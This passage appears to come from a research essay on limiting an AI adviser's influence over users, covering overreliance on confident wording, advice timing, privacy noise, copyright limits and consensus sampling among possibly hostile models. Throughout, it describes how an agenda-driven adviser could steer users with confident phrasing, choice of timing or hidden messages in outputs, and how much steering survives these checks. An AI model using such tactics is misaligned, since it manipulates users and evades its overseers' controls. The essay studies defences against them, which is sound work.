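| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
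| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All of these figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 answers for each phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be an accident. Changing "not entirely sure" to "certain" reduces the share of people who would not rely on the answer from 92% to 4%, a factor of 23, which is too large to be an accident. If one person's chance of not relying on the answer changed by that factor, the phrase alone would use an influence budget of about 3.1. An adviser with an agenda could say "I am certain" about the option it wanted and "I'm not entirely sure" about the alternative.

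*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used a similar test with geography questions. Participants saw the start of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose between using the answer and looking it up later. In every language tested, people relied more on replies that expressed strong confidence than on those that expressed weak or moderate confidence. However, looking up the capital of Malawi takes little time, and people might treat the same phrases differently when checking takes a week or when they need to decide at once.

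Hedges work best when an adviser places them only on its mistakes. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added hedges to only those AI statements they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. No real adviser knows all of its own mistakes. When the system placed hedges by its own estimate of uncertainty, acceptance of the errors it left unhedged rose from 56% to 62%. The rise is small and may be chance, but it is what one would expect if people who had got used to seeing hedges took a statement without one as a sign of confidence.

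How a system displays its uncertainty can also reverse the effect. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, another also saw an uncertainty score for each answer, a third saw a score for each step in the reasoning, and the fourth saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

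Highlighting individual words raised agreement with the model from 67.4% to 73.0%. The other two displays made no significant difference to agreement, and none of the three significantly changed how often people answered correctly. When people saw scores for each reasoning step, they opened the model's links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and they also searched the web less. One participant said the AI tool seemed to have already summarised everything important.

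So a display meant to encourage caution led people to look at less outside evidence, much as the AI system's advice led the clinician in Chen and colleagues' example to stop testing. The three displays looked very different, though, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from the effect of design. Villavicencio and colleagues mention an earlier finding that opening with "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did, so a warning's effect may depend on whether it is in the first person.

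### Advising less often

An adviser could also speak less often. This would limit its total influence if each message kept the same effect, but an experiment with 1,096 people suggests that rarer messages have larger effects. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), each participant read short descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss their trial or be arrested again if released. Some participants then saw an algorithm's estimate for every defendant and could revise their own, while others saw it for only some defendants.

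Noti and Chen measured influence by how far a participant moved toward the algorithm's estimate, where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting it exactly. The last column of the table shows this measure multiplied by the share of estimates that came with advice, as a rough guide to total influence.

| When the participant saw advice | Share of estimates | Influence per message | Rough total |
|---|---|---|---|
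| Every time | 100% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| At random | 25% | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| When a trained program expected it to help | 37% | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| When it was in fact more accurate than the participant | 39% | 0.79 | 0.31 |

Cutting advice to 37% of cases would have reduced the total to about 0.12 if people had responded to each message as before, but the total barely changed. Even with random timing, removing three quarters of the messages reduced the total by only about 40%.

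The difference in frequency may not fully explain the gap. When a program chose when to give advice, the message warned participants that their own estimate was "likely to have high error", which gave them a good reason to pay attention. Participants who received advice at random also got a message from "your algorithmic assistant", but without that warning, and Noti and Chen accept that this difference in framing could account for part of the gap. They therefore also looked within the random group, where some people happened to get more advice than others. People who got less advice responded to it more strongly, with a correlation of −0.29 between frequency and influence. Noti and Chen call this the scarcity effect. It is fairly weak, accounting for about 8% of the variation in influence between people.

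The scarcity effect works against the growth of reliance in Oberman's model, where every message that builds reliance makes the user more likely to follow the next. Both could be true over different periods, since the experiment took about 20 minutes and Oberman has months in mind. In practice, an influence cap that limits the number of messages doesn't limit how much each one influences the user. If a regulator allowed an adviser one message a month, users might treat it as an alarm.

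Well-timed advice improved the estimates. On a scale where a perfect score is 1, participants averaged 0.719 without advice, 0.755 with advice at random times, 0.770 with constant advice and 0.781 when the trained program chose when to advise. Advising less often was therefore better than constant advice only when the timing was chosen well, and an adviser with an agenda would choose the timing to suit that agenda.

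Constant advice also changed people's judgements before they saw the next piece of advice. Participants who never saw the algorithm's estimates rated a defendant's risk as zero 10.5% of the time, and they were more accurate than usual when they did. The algorithm never gave a rating of zero, and participants who saw its estimates every time almost never did either. Those who received advice only when the trained program predicted it would help still gave zero 11.0% of the time. A regular user's initial judgement is therefore a doubtful baseline, because earlier advice may already have influenced it.

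### Why an average effect is not a cap

Some hedges do reduce people's reliance on average, but the average can conceal very different effects on individuals. When acceptance of wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, each person's chance of accepting them might have fallen from 59% to 34%, a change that would fit within an influence budget of about 0.55. The same averages could equally have come from a quarter of the people switching from certain acceptance to certain rejection while the rest did not change at all, and no finite budget would cover those reversals.

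A company also could not easily find out which was happening among its own users. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, notes that records of these conversations show what users write next but mostly not what they believe or later decide. An experiment can measure decisions, but only for the people, wording and questions it includes. An adviser that can choose its own words could look for a phrase that no experiment had covered.

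A separate program could attach "I am certain" or "I'm not sure" to each recommendation at random, with almost the same odds whatever the adviser believed. This would cap the influence of the adviser's stated confidence, but the recommendation itself would still depend entirely on the adviser's draft. To cap the recommendation's influence too, the program would have to randomise which option it named, which would amount to randomized response with a hedge added.

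## Which decisions can tolerate less reliable advice?

Under a budget of 0.1, advice is right only 52.5% of the time. That is almost worthless to a shopkeeper who stands to lose $10,000, but someone choosing a film might hardly notice the errors. The harm from unreliable advice depends on how much worse the other options are, how easily the user can spot a bad suggestion, and whether the user can undo the choice. It also depends on whether errors cancel out over many cases and whether it helps if different people choose differently.

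### When the second best will do

The expected loss from noisy advice is the chance of missing the best option multiplied by the gap between that option and the one the user gets instead. The gap can be small. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) uses data from a trial of two versions of a business school's website. With the better version, 32.4% of visitors clicked through to an application, compared with 29.5% with the other. An adviser that picked the better version 52.5% of the time would average 31.0%, only about 4% fewer clicks than always picking the better version.

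But a coin toss would average almost the same, and even a perfect adviser would add only about 1.5 clicks per hundred visitors. When all the options are nearly equal, advice adds little. Less reliable advice is more useful when a long list contains several similarly good options among many bad ones, because the adviser can steer the user toward the good group without identifying the best option.

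*Privacy-Preserving Personalized Recommender Systems*, by Fu and colleagues, shows that this is also the best way to recommend products under differential privacy. They want to stop anybody who intercepts a recommendation from learning the customer's preferences. In their model, the seller sets a threshold in the customer's ranking of products, then recommends each product above it with the same high probability and each product below it with the same low probability.

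Suppose a shop has 100 products and ε is 3. Randomized response would show the customer's favourite 17% of the time and one of the top ten 24% of the time. A threshold policy with the same budget can make each of the top ten about 20 times as likely to appear as each of the other 90. It then shows one of the top ten 69% of the time, although it shows the favourite only 7% of the time. (A dishonest adviser could put the ten worst products above the threshold, and customers would see one of those 69% of the time.)

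Even with honest rankings, 31% of the recommendations in this example come from the other 90 products. That is acceptable when recommending novels but not medicines. UNSW BusinessThink's *How AI recommendations can balance privacy with accuracy* reports that the retailer Target began adding irrelevant products to its recommendations after its algorithm recommended maternity products to a teenager who had not yet told her family she was pregnant. Customers lose little more than a moment looking at an irrelevant product.

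Fu and colleagues find that the noise leaves customers worse off if prices are fixed, because the recommended products suit them less well. If retailers set their own prices, customers may end up better or worse off, because the noise can also save them money. Accurate recommendations let retailers charge more to people who particularly want a product.

### Checking and undoing

If the user tests a suggestion before acting on it, a bad suggestion caught by the test costs only the price of testing. Suppose acting on a bad suggestion costs $1,000, and a $20 check catches nine bad suggestions out of ten. If the advice is wrong 47.5% of the time, the user loses $475 on average without the check and about $68 with it, assuming the user goes straight to the right option after the check rejects a suggestion.

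With only two options, though, the user gets the answer mostly from the check and could manage without the adviser. Noisy advice is more useful when there are too many options to check them all, as there were for the mechanic with ten possible boiler faults. The check also has to be cheap. *The Value of AI Advice* notes that having two radiologists read each image improves accuracy, but that American hospitals have not widely adopted the practice because it doubles the cost of diagnosis.

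Being able to undo a choice limits how long a mistake lasts. If the wrong phone plan costs an extra $20 a month, a customer who can cancel after one month risks $20, but a customer with a two-year contract risks $480. At a 47.5% chance of error, the expected losses are $9.50 and $228. The consequences need to be reversible too, because stopping a drug that has caused a stroke doesn't reverse the stroke.

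Decisions that can tolerate noisy advice often have less need for a cap on the adviser's influence. If users can easily check the advice or reverse the decision, they can catch or undo deliberate errors as well as random ones, which protects them from an adviser with bad intentions. They are also protected when all the options are about equally good.

### The warfarin study

Medicine provides the clearest evidence that noise can be dangerous. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014), Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues studied formulas that recommend a starting dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little can leave a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients and depends partly on two genes.

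Researchers fit these formulas to the records of earlier patients. Fredrikson and colleagues showed that someone who knows a patient's dose and a few background facts can use the formula to make a good guess at one of the patient's genes. They then tested whether differential privacy could prevent this without harming the people who receive the recommended doses. The noise in this study was meant to protect data, not to limit the formula's influence over doctors or patients.

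The researchers fitted the dosing formulas to 2,644 patients and drew simulated patients from another 853. One private method added noise while fitting the formula, and another fitted it to artificial records generated from noisy counts. The privacy budgets were 0.25, 1, 5, 20 and 100. Each simulated patient went through 90 days of treatment three times, with a different starting dose each time: the standard fixed dose of 10 mg a day, a dose from the ordinary formula, and a dose from a private formula.

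The chosen starting dose applied for two days, and the formulas continued to scale the doses until day 7. From day 8, the same rules governed every patient's treatment. Simulated clinics measured how quickly each patient's blood clotted and adjusted the dose. The researchers then used published figures to convert the daily clotting levels into risks.

| Risk compared with the fixed starting dose | ε of 5 or less | ε of 20 or more |
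|---|---|---|
| Stroke | Higher with both private methods | Lower with both |
| Bleeding | Higher with noisy fitting; with artificial records, significantly higher only at ε of 1 or less | Lower with artificial records; no significant change with noisy fitting |
| Death | Higher with both | Lower with both |

Risk increased by up to 26%. The privacy protection worked well only at budgets of 1 or less, so none of the budgets tested both hid the patients' genes and improved on the fixed dose.

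In Fredrikson and colleagues' simulation, a poor starting dose of warfarin did enough harm before it was corrected to raise the total risk over 90 days. They had considered that a bad starting dose might matter only briefly, since a blood test reveals the error and the doctor can change the dose.

How much noise a decision can tolerate depends partly on what the person would do without the advice. A shopkeeper who would otherwise toss a coin can't do worse on average by following an honest adviser's noisy recommendation, but a patient who would otherwise receive a reasonable standard dose can do worse. The private methods add their noise once, when they produce the dosing formula, so the same errors affect every patient treated with it, and treating more patients does not average them out.

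These results don't show what influence budget a regulator should set for a medical adviser, because ε here measures how much one patient's record can change the formula. They also reflect the methods of the time. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* presents a newer method as more effective than the noisy-fitting one on the same warfarin data, which gives some reason to think a private formula could now be safer at a given budget. The simulation is still good evidence that a mistake can do unacceptable harm even when it is easy to detect and correct.

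### When errors cancel

A survey can tolerate noisy answers because it only needs the total, and some decisions are similar. Suppose an adviser tells a company how many crates of lemonade each of its 400 branches will need, and noise puts each figure off by about 10 crates in either direction. The errors partly cancel, so the total is off by about 200 crates (10 multiplied by the square root of 400), or half a crate per branch. If the company keeps its stock in one warehouse and sends crates out as branches run short, the noise will hardly matter. If it delivers a week's supply to each branch in advance, each branch will get about 10 crates too many or too few.

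Averaging helps less with choices such as the shopkeeper's, because adding more shopkeepers makes the total more predictable but doesn't raise the share who choose well. If 10,000 shopkeepers with no opinion of their own each receive advice with a budget of 0.1, about 5,250 will pick the right lease, give or take 100. Somebody insuring all of them could rely on roughly 250 more right choices than coin tosses would give, but about 4,750 shopkeepers would still pick the bad lease.

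The effects of an agenda also don't cancel out over large numbers of tenants, because an adviser that secretly favours one landlord pushes them all in the same direction. The cap still helps, because it limits the landlord's gain to about 250 tenants out of 10,000. A cap contributes more here than where the user can easily check the advice, since such a check, unlike the cancelling of random errors, also protects against a dishonest adviser.

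### Spreading drivers over the roads

It is sometimes better for people to receive different advice. Suppose 1,000 drivers can cross a river by either of two bridges, and a crossing takes ten minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars on that bridge. If an app sends everybody to the same bridge, each crossing takes 20 minutes. If the app randomises each driver's recommendation separately with a budget of 0.1, about 525 drivers take one bridge and 475 take the other. The average crossing then takes just over 15 minutes, which is almost the best possible.

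Noise does little harm here because the bridges are equally good until one fills up. But if one bridge were closed, the same app would still send 475 drivers to it.

*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in three Italian cities, using routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. The share of drivers who followed a service rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took a slightly random version of the fastest route. The table gives results for heavy traffic, with ranges covering the different services.

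| City | Fall in the number of road segments used when everybody follows the service | Carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8% to 14.3% | Lowest when 70% to 80% of drivers follow |
| Milan | 3.8% to 6.9% | With Google Maps and TomTom, 19% to 22% lower when everybody follows |
| Rome | 9.7% to 14.3% | Lowest when 20% to 70% follow, depending on the service; with more followers, up to 9.1% higher than with none |

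Limiting how many drivers follow the advice would have reduced emissions in Rome but increased them in Milan for most services. The services moved traffic onto lightly used major roads in Milan but onto already busy roads in Rome, which may explain why emissions rose in Rome. The simulations varied how many drivers followed the advice, which resembles changing the influence share across a population, but they did not make the advice itself more random.

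*The Effects of Route Randomization on Urban Emissions* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2023), an earlier simulation by much the same team, added a random element to recommended routes and found that the benefits grew with the amount of randomness up to a certain point. *How routing strategies impact urban emissions* (Cornacchia, Mauro and colleagues, 2022) found that emissions were highest when either all drivers or no drivers followed an app, and lower when about half followed it and the rest took partly random routes.

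Randomness can also help when traffic information is out of date. In *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion*, Krall, Burg and colleagues (2021) model two identical roads and drivers who choose between them using old travel times. Too many drivers take the road that was faster, and it becomes crowded. When the app later reports the slowdown, too many drivers switch to the other road. If the delay is long enough, the swings grow until both roads jam.

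Krall and colleagues find that averaging the reported travel times over a longer period can prevent this, as can having fewer drivers follow the reports. But averaging backfires if the information was nearly current, because it makes the information older.

In their model, if the app lists one road as faster by the time it takes to drive an empty road, a driver is 2.7 times as likely to choose it. At the level of traffic in their illustrations, making choices random enough to reduce that ratio to 1.8 would stop small imbalances from growing, however old the information was. Limiting how strongly each driver responds would therefore protect all drivers.

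*Informational Braess' Paradox* (2016) identifies conditions under which drivers who receive accurate information about additional routes end up in more congestion than before. In all these cases, one driver's choice affects other drivers' journeys. A patient choosing between two operations gets no similar benefit when other patients choose differently.

### Experiments that need some randomness

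Variety also produces information. A company that wants to know which of two web pages works better shows some visitors a page chosen at random and everyone else the page that has done better so far. Ponte and Ferecatu point out that the random choices can also protect privacy.

In their example, an online bookshop recommends a fantasy novel to a customer called Jamie. A tracking program on the page detects the recommendation and infers that Jamie likes fantasy. If the shop might have picked the novel at random, the recommendation reveals less. A tracker that initially put the chance that Jamie likes fantasy at 20% could raise it to about 21% with a privacy budget of 0.05, or to about 40% with a budget of 1. These figures cover only what the shop displays. If the tracker also detects Jamie clicking on the novel, it can infer more.

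The mechanism is randomized response, so the share of random choices depends on both the budget and the number of options. With a budget of 3, the shop has to choose at random for about 10% of visitors if there are two options and 30% if there are eight.

Ponte and Ferecatu simulated such experiments with up to a million visitors, using the click rates from the business school's website. A company that kept the same random share throughout did best with a medium budget. With a very small budget, it showed nearly half of its visitors the worse page. It tested too little when the budget was very large, and could settle on the worse page after a run of early luck. When the budget was above the best level, lowering it improved both privacy and results.

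A company can avoid this trade-off by testing heavily at the start and less later. It would show most of its early visitors random pages anyway, so the privacy limit doesn't worsen its results until the company is ready to stop testing. In the simulations, this strategy's results improved as the budget grew, then levelled off at about those of a company with no privacy limit.

The learning leaves early visitors worse off and benefits the company and later visitors. That seems fair enough when the early visitors just see a slightly less appealing web page. But a user with a single important decision to make gets no later benefit to make up for a random recommendation.

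### Dividing a budget between decisions

An adviser that helps with many decisions could spread its influence budget across all of them or save it for a few. Whether the budgets of separate decisions add up depends on what the cap is meant to prevent. In Ponte and Ferecatu's framework, budgets add up across experiments, because the same customer might appear in all of them, but not across visitors to one experiment, because each visitor takes part only once. A single agenda could shape all of an adviser's recommendations, so somebody worried about the combined effect should add the budgets together, even if the decisions belong to different users.

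Suppose the budgets add, every decision has the same stake, and the users have no opinions of their own. The table uses the reliability formula for randomized response to compare two ways of allocating a total budget. The number of "extra right choices" is how many more decisions, on average, give the user the adviser's correct first choice than a blind draw would.

| Options per decision | Total budget | Extra right choices if spread at 0.1 per decision | Extra right choices if spent on one decision |
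|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 (over 30 decisions) | 0.45 |
| 100 | 6 | 0.06 (over 60 decisions) | 0.79 |

With two options, the first part of the budget improves the choice most. Raising ε from 0 to 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of the right choice, but raising it from 2.9 to 3 adds only about half a point. So it is better to give every decision a little of the budget.

With 100 options, the first 0.1 of budget adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the probability of the adviser's first choice. It makes that choice 1.105 times as likely as each of the others, but there are 99 others. Each further 0.1 multiplies the ratio by 1.105 again. At a budget of about 4.6, the first choice is as likely as all the others put together, and another 0.1 adds 2.5 points. If each of 60 decisions gets only a small budget, none of them reaches the range where the budget would be effective.

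The chance p of making the right choice grows at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of budget, which is highest when p is one half. With two options, p starts at one half, so each added unit of budget helps less than the last. With more than two, p starts lower, so each added unit helps more than the last until p reaches one half, and less after that. In that case, there is a best amount of budget to use per decision if the total is large enough to cover several decisions.

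| Options | Best budget per decision | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | As little as possible | Just over 50% |
| 3 | About 1 | 58% |
| 10 | About 3.2 | 73% |
| 100 | About 6.3 | 85% |

With 100 options and a total budget of 63, ten decisions at 6.3 each produce about 8.4 extra right choices. Spreading the same budget over 630 decisions produces about 0.7, and using it all on one produces 0.99. If any of the ten best options would do, a threshold policy like the one in Fu and colleagues' model reduces the problem to one with ten options, and the best budget per decision falls from 6.3 to about 3.2.

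The case for spreading the budget over two-option decisions depends heavily on users having no opinion of their own. Users who are 60% sure of their own choice and know how likely the advice is to be right would, like the earlier shopkeeper, ignore all thirty recommendations. For them, a budget of 3 works best when split evenly between two decisions, which produces about 0.44 extra right choices, compared with 0.35 when it is all spent on one.

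### Unequal stakes

Ponte and Ferecatu address the same problem for a company that runs many experiments under one privacy budget. They move budget toward whichever experiment would gain more from a little extra, until the gains are equal. In their example, one experiment has 1,000 visitors and the other has 10,000. With a total budget of 4, both get a share, but with 1.5 the larger experiment gets everything, because the last bit of budget still helps it more than the first bit would help the smaller one.

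They also applied the method to 78 experiments run by the fashion retailer ASOS, with an average of 21 million visitors per experiment. In simulations, it often produced substantially more clicks than splitting the budget equally. The advantage was largest for total budgets of about 5 to 20, because no division helped much when the total was tiny, and an equal split did nearly as well when it was very large.

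A division of the budget may not be the best one even if every decision would gain equally from a little more. In the example with 60 decisions and 100 options, an equal split meets this condition but does far worse than giving the whole budget to one decision. The rule works when each addition to the budget helps less than the one before, as happens with two options. When additions help more at first, we also need to compare the total gains from different divisions.

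Unequal stakes can reverse the earlier answer for two-option decisions. Suppose one of the 30 decisions is worth $10,000 and the other 29 are worth $100 each. Spreading a budget of 3 evenly gains about $320, while giving it all to the large decision gains about $4,530. The large decision should get the first 6 units of any budget. Even a decision with only twice the stake of the others should get the first 1.8 units.

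Even when the stakes are high, advice is useful only if it improves on what the user would do alone. *The Value of AI Advice* proposes selective advisers, which give advice only when its expected benefit outweighs its drawbacks, mainly the time experts spend on advice that conflicts with their own judgement. Only conflicting advice can improve a decision. The framework also accounts for how likely each expert is to be wrong and to accept a correction, and how much the organisation loses from a wrong decision. A less accurate adviser can therefore be better for a particular expert if it is more reliable on the cases that expert tends to get wrong.

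Suppose an expert accepts conflicting advice half the time, whether or not it is right, and spends an average of $150 worth of time considering the advice. In a $10,000 decision between two options, the expert is right 95% of the time and the adviser 97%. The advice raises the expert's accuracy by one point, which is worth $100, so the adviser should not give it. In a $2,000 decision between two options, the expert is right 60% of the time and the adviser 90%. The advice adds 15 points, worth $300, so it is worth giving even though the stake is only a fifth as large.

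People may respond more strongly to an adviser that speaks rarely, as Noti and Chen's participants did, so each message could use more of the influence budget than the enforcer expects. Concentrating the budget on the large decision also concentrates the possible harm, since a dishonest adviser could cost the user the same $4,530 there. An adviser that chose when to use the budget could save it all for its own agenda, so the user, or someone else outside the adviser's control, has to judge the stakes and divide the budget before seeing the advice.

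## Can the adviser's own agenda be limited while the facts get through?

A shopkeeper who works out 17% of $2,340 in his head and gets $420 will change his answer to $397.80 when he checks it on a calculator. An influence budget of 0.1 would forbid such a large change. But any working calculator would have shown the same number, so his new answer doesn't depend on which one he used.

This suggests the strongest reply to the argument that a tightly capped adviser is useless. The cap could cover only the part of the advice that depends on which adviser the user asked, and leave the part that depends on the facts unlimited. For any two advisers i and j, any facts x and any decision d, it would require

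Pr[d | facts x, adviser i] ≤ e^ε · Pr[d | facts x, adviser j].

The facts are the same on both sides of the comparison, so this doesn't limit how much the decision can change when the facts change. Even with ε at 0.1, a shopkeeper who is 99% likely to take the bad lease can end up 99% likely to take the good one, if every adviser would have had that effect on him. Surprising advice uses up much of an ordinary influence budget, but it uses none of this one as long as other advisers would give it too.

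Comparing advisers separates agenda from fact imperfectly. An agenda that all the advisers share gets through because it creates no difference between them. Important knowledge that only one adviser has does create a difference, so the cap limits it as if it were an agenda.

### Personal advice from shared data

Privacy researchers have already had to exempt useful influence from a cap on influence. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2012) studies programs that collect private information from many people and suggest an action to each, as a navigation app does. Ordinary differential privacy would make such an app useless, because changing one driver's destination could hardly change any of the app's output, including that driver's own directions. A driver bound for the airport would get almost the same directions as one bound for the beach.

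Their solution, joint differential privacy, leaves a person's own advice out of the limit. Let t be one person's information, t′ a different version of it, and M₋(t) the suggestions that everybody else receives. For every person and every set S of possible suggestions to the others,

Pr[M₋(t) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M₋(t′) ∈ S] + δ.

A driver's directions can now depend fully on that driver's destination but hardly at all on any other single driver's. This guarantee holds even if all the other drivers compare their directions, provided the protected driver keeps their own directions private.

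Kearns and colleagues wanted this limit mainly to stop people manipulating the recommendations by withholding information. In their example, a crowd chooses between the beach and the mountains. A person's payoff is 10 if everybody goes to the place that person prefers and 5 if everybody goes to the other. A badly designed program sends everybody to whichever place the minority prefers. If mountain lovers are only just in the majority, one of them can withdraw from the program, switch the whole crowd to the mountains and double their payoff. Joint differential privacy prevents this by limiting how much one person's withdrawal can change the advice to others.

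The method needs large groups. When each person's effect on the others is inversely proportional to the size of the group, the error in Kearns and colleagues' guarantee falls roughly with the fourth root of the number of people. Halving the error therefore takes about 16 times as many people.

Joint differential privacy shows that a cap on influence can be selective, but it doesn't limit an adviser's agenda. A navigation app that sent every driver past its owner's petrol station could satisfy the definition perfectly, because the detour wouldn't depend on any other driver's data.

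### Ideas without the wording

Copyright law makes a distinction closer to the one between facts and agenda. Anybody may use the ideas in a novel, but not copy its text. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn this into a limit called near access-freeness. For each protected work C, they compare the model p with a "safe" model trained without access to C. The model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every work C and every output y,

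p(y | x) ≤ 2^k · safe(y | x).

At k = 1, no output can be more than twice as likely as it would be under the safe model, which had no access to the work C. The safe model can learn common ideas from other sources, so the limit hardly affects them. But it would almost never produce a long passage found only in C, so that passage stays very unlikely even when its probability is multiplied by 2^k.

Vyas and colleagues achieve this without adding noise. They split the training data in two so that each protected work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. A combined model then gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. In their simplest example, each model recites a different memorised work half of the time, and the two models otherwise behave identically. Each recited work has zero probability under the other model, so the combined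 model never recites either work. The remaining outputs become twice as likely as they were under either model, so k is 1.

Vyas and colleagues also tested a related method on a collection of small images in which copies of two pictures made up about 2% of the training data. The method discarded 3.5% of the generated images, and none of the 2,000 images they then sampled copied either picture. The limit was about 500 bits, which allows an image to be up to 2^500 times as probable as it would be under a safe model. Even that limit might be meaningful for images, because they estimate that a safe model would reproduce a particular picture with a probability of about 2^−7680.

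Even if an adviser can at most double the probability of any recommendation, a hostile one can still choose between two evenly matched leases. If a neutral adviser would recommend each lease half the time, the hostile adviser can recommend the one it prefers every time. The same is true of Taylor's quantilizer with a limit of two.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that the combined model can still recite a protected work word for word when a prompt describes only the work's ideas. For example, one model might respond to such a prompt by reciting a poem, while the other, which has never seen the poem, picks one of a billion short texts at random. The poem is the only text that both might produce, and the smaller of its two probabilities is one in a billion. Because the combined model's probabilities must add up to 1, it recites the poem with certainty.

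Cohen also shows that a user can recover protected text a few bits at a time over many prompts. He reports a legal objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. A similar objection applies to advice, because a client who loses their savings is no better off if every other adviser would have recommended the same bad investment.

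### Consensus sampling, step by step

We can't be certain that any adviser is free of an agenda, but several advisers might check one another. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) adapts the copyright method to groups of models in which some may be hostile. The method targets harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an answer, such as a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture. It relies on the idea that an answer is more likely to be safe if several models could well have given it.

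Each of the k models must be able to produce answers and to calculate how likely it was to give any proposed answer. The operator chooses s, the number of models assumed to be safe, without having to know which ones they are. The operator also chooses R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Find the probability that each model gives to this answer, and sort these probabilities from smallest to largest.
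3. Accept the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest divided by the average of all k.

If the method accepts the answer, the user receives it. Otherwise the method starts another round. After R unsuccessful rounds it abstains, meaning it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three advisers and s is 2. The first recommends option A with probability 0.7 and option B with probability 0.3. The second recommends A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The third always recommends option C.

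| Option | Advisers' probabilities | Chance of drawing it | Chance of accepting it | Chance of sending it in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The user never receives option C, even though the method consults the third adviser a third of the time. Each round succeeds with probability 0.45, so four rounds all fail with probability 0.55⁴, or about 9%.

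Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the chance of sending a particular answer is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it, which equals the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to it. This is at most the average for any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all harmful answers and all R rounds gives the bound.

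If two of three advisers are honest and each would recommend a fraudulent scheme one time in a million, a system using four rounds will recommend it at most four times in a million, even if the third adviser always does. The operator doesn't need a list of harmful answers, because the bound holds for any set of answers.

Kalai and colleagues also measure how much the hostile models can control. They prove that the result is the same as if the safe models had written R drafts and the hostile models could only choose which draft to send, or send none. With R + 1 choices, the hostile models control at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits for four rounds.

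The method works well for the calculator. If two calculators work correctly and a third always shows a wrong number, the wrong number never reaches the shopkeeper. The bad calculator can only cause an abstention, which happens one time in 16 with four rounds. Otherwise the shopkeeper gets the correct figure, however far it is from his own guess.

### What a hostile adviser can still do

A choice between two options takes only one bit, so 2.3 bits can leave a hostile adviser plenty of influence. In the example with three advisers, the third gains nothing by recommending C, because neither of the others would ever suggest it, but it can do better by backing A or B.

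| What the third adviser always recommends | User receives A | User receives B | No answer after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 19% | 0.2% |
| B | 45% | 53% | 1.5% |
| C | 61% | 30% | 9% |

If the third adviser changes its recommendation from A to B, the user becomes 2.8 times as likely to receive B. If the user always follows the advice, allowing this change requires a budget of about 1 in the comparison between advisers. Consensus sampling blocks bizarre advice but allows a good deal of steering between ordinary options.

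The hostile adviser can change the recommendation less often when the facts are clear. If the first two advisers each recommended A 99% of the time, the third could raise the chance of B only from 1% to about 2%.

An adviser's own agenda also has less influence in a larger group. Suppose ten honest advisers each recommend A 65% of the time and B 35% of the time, one hostile adviser joins them, and s is 10. The user then receives B between 33% and 37% of the time, whichever option the hostile adviser backs. Keeping to that range needs a budget of only about 0.14, yet the honest advisers can still completely overturn the user's opinion. As with averaging many sources, this works only if the ten don't secretly share an agenda.

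Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same models can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk. A better acceptance rule therefore could not remove the remaining influence without abstaining more often.

### When advisers rarely give the same answer

Consensus sampling depends on overlap between the safe models. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities, which is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 in the example. With three models and s at 2, each round succeeds with a probability of at least half the overlap. If the overlap is only 0.2, nine rounds in ten could fail. The operator would then need 29 rounds to bring abstentions below 5%, but this would also raise the limit on risk to 29 times the safe models' average.

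Advisers' long answers tend to overlap very little, even when the advisers agree. If one adviser always writes "Take lease A" and another always writes "I would choose lease A", their overlap is zero. Kalai and colleagues suggest that large models could give short hints to a smaller, more trusted model, which would then write the answer. They also point out that overlap is easier to get with yes-or-no questions or tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas.

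A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources. Two sources produced ordinary images, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with the number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained 37% of the time with one round and never with four.

This was an easy test because the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. The test also used only 30 prompts, so the true rate of unsafe pictures could have been as high as about 12%.

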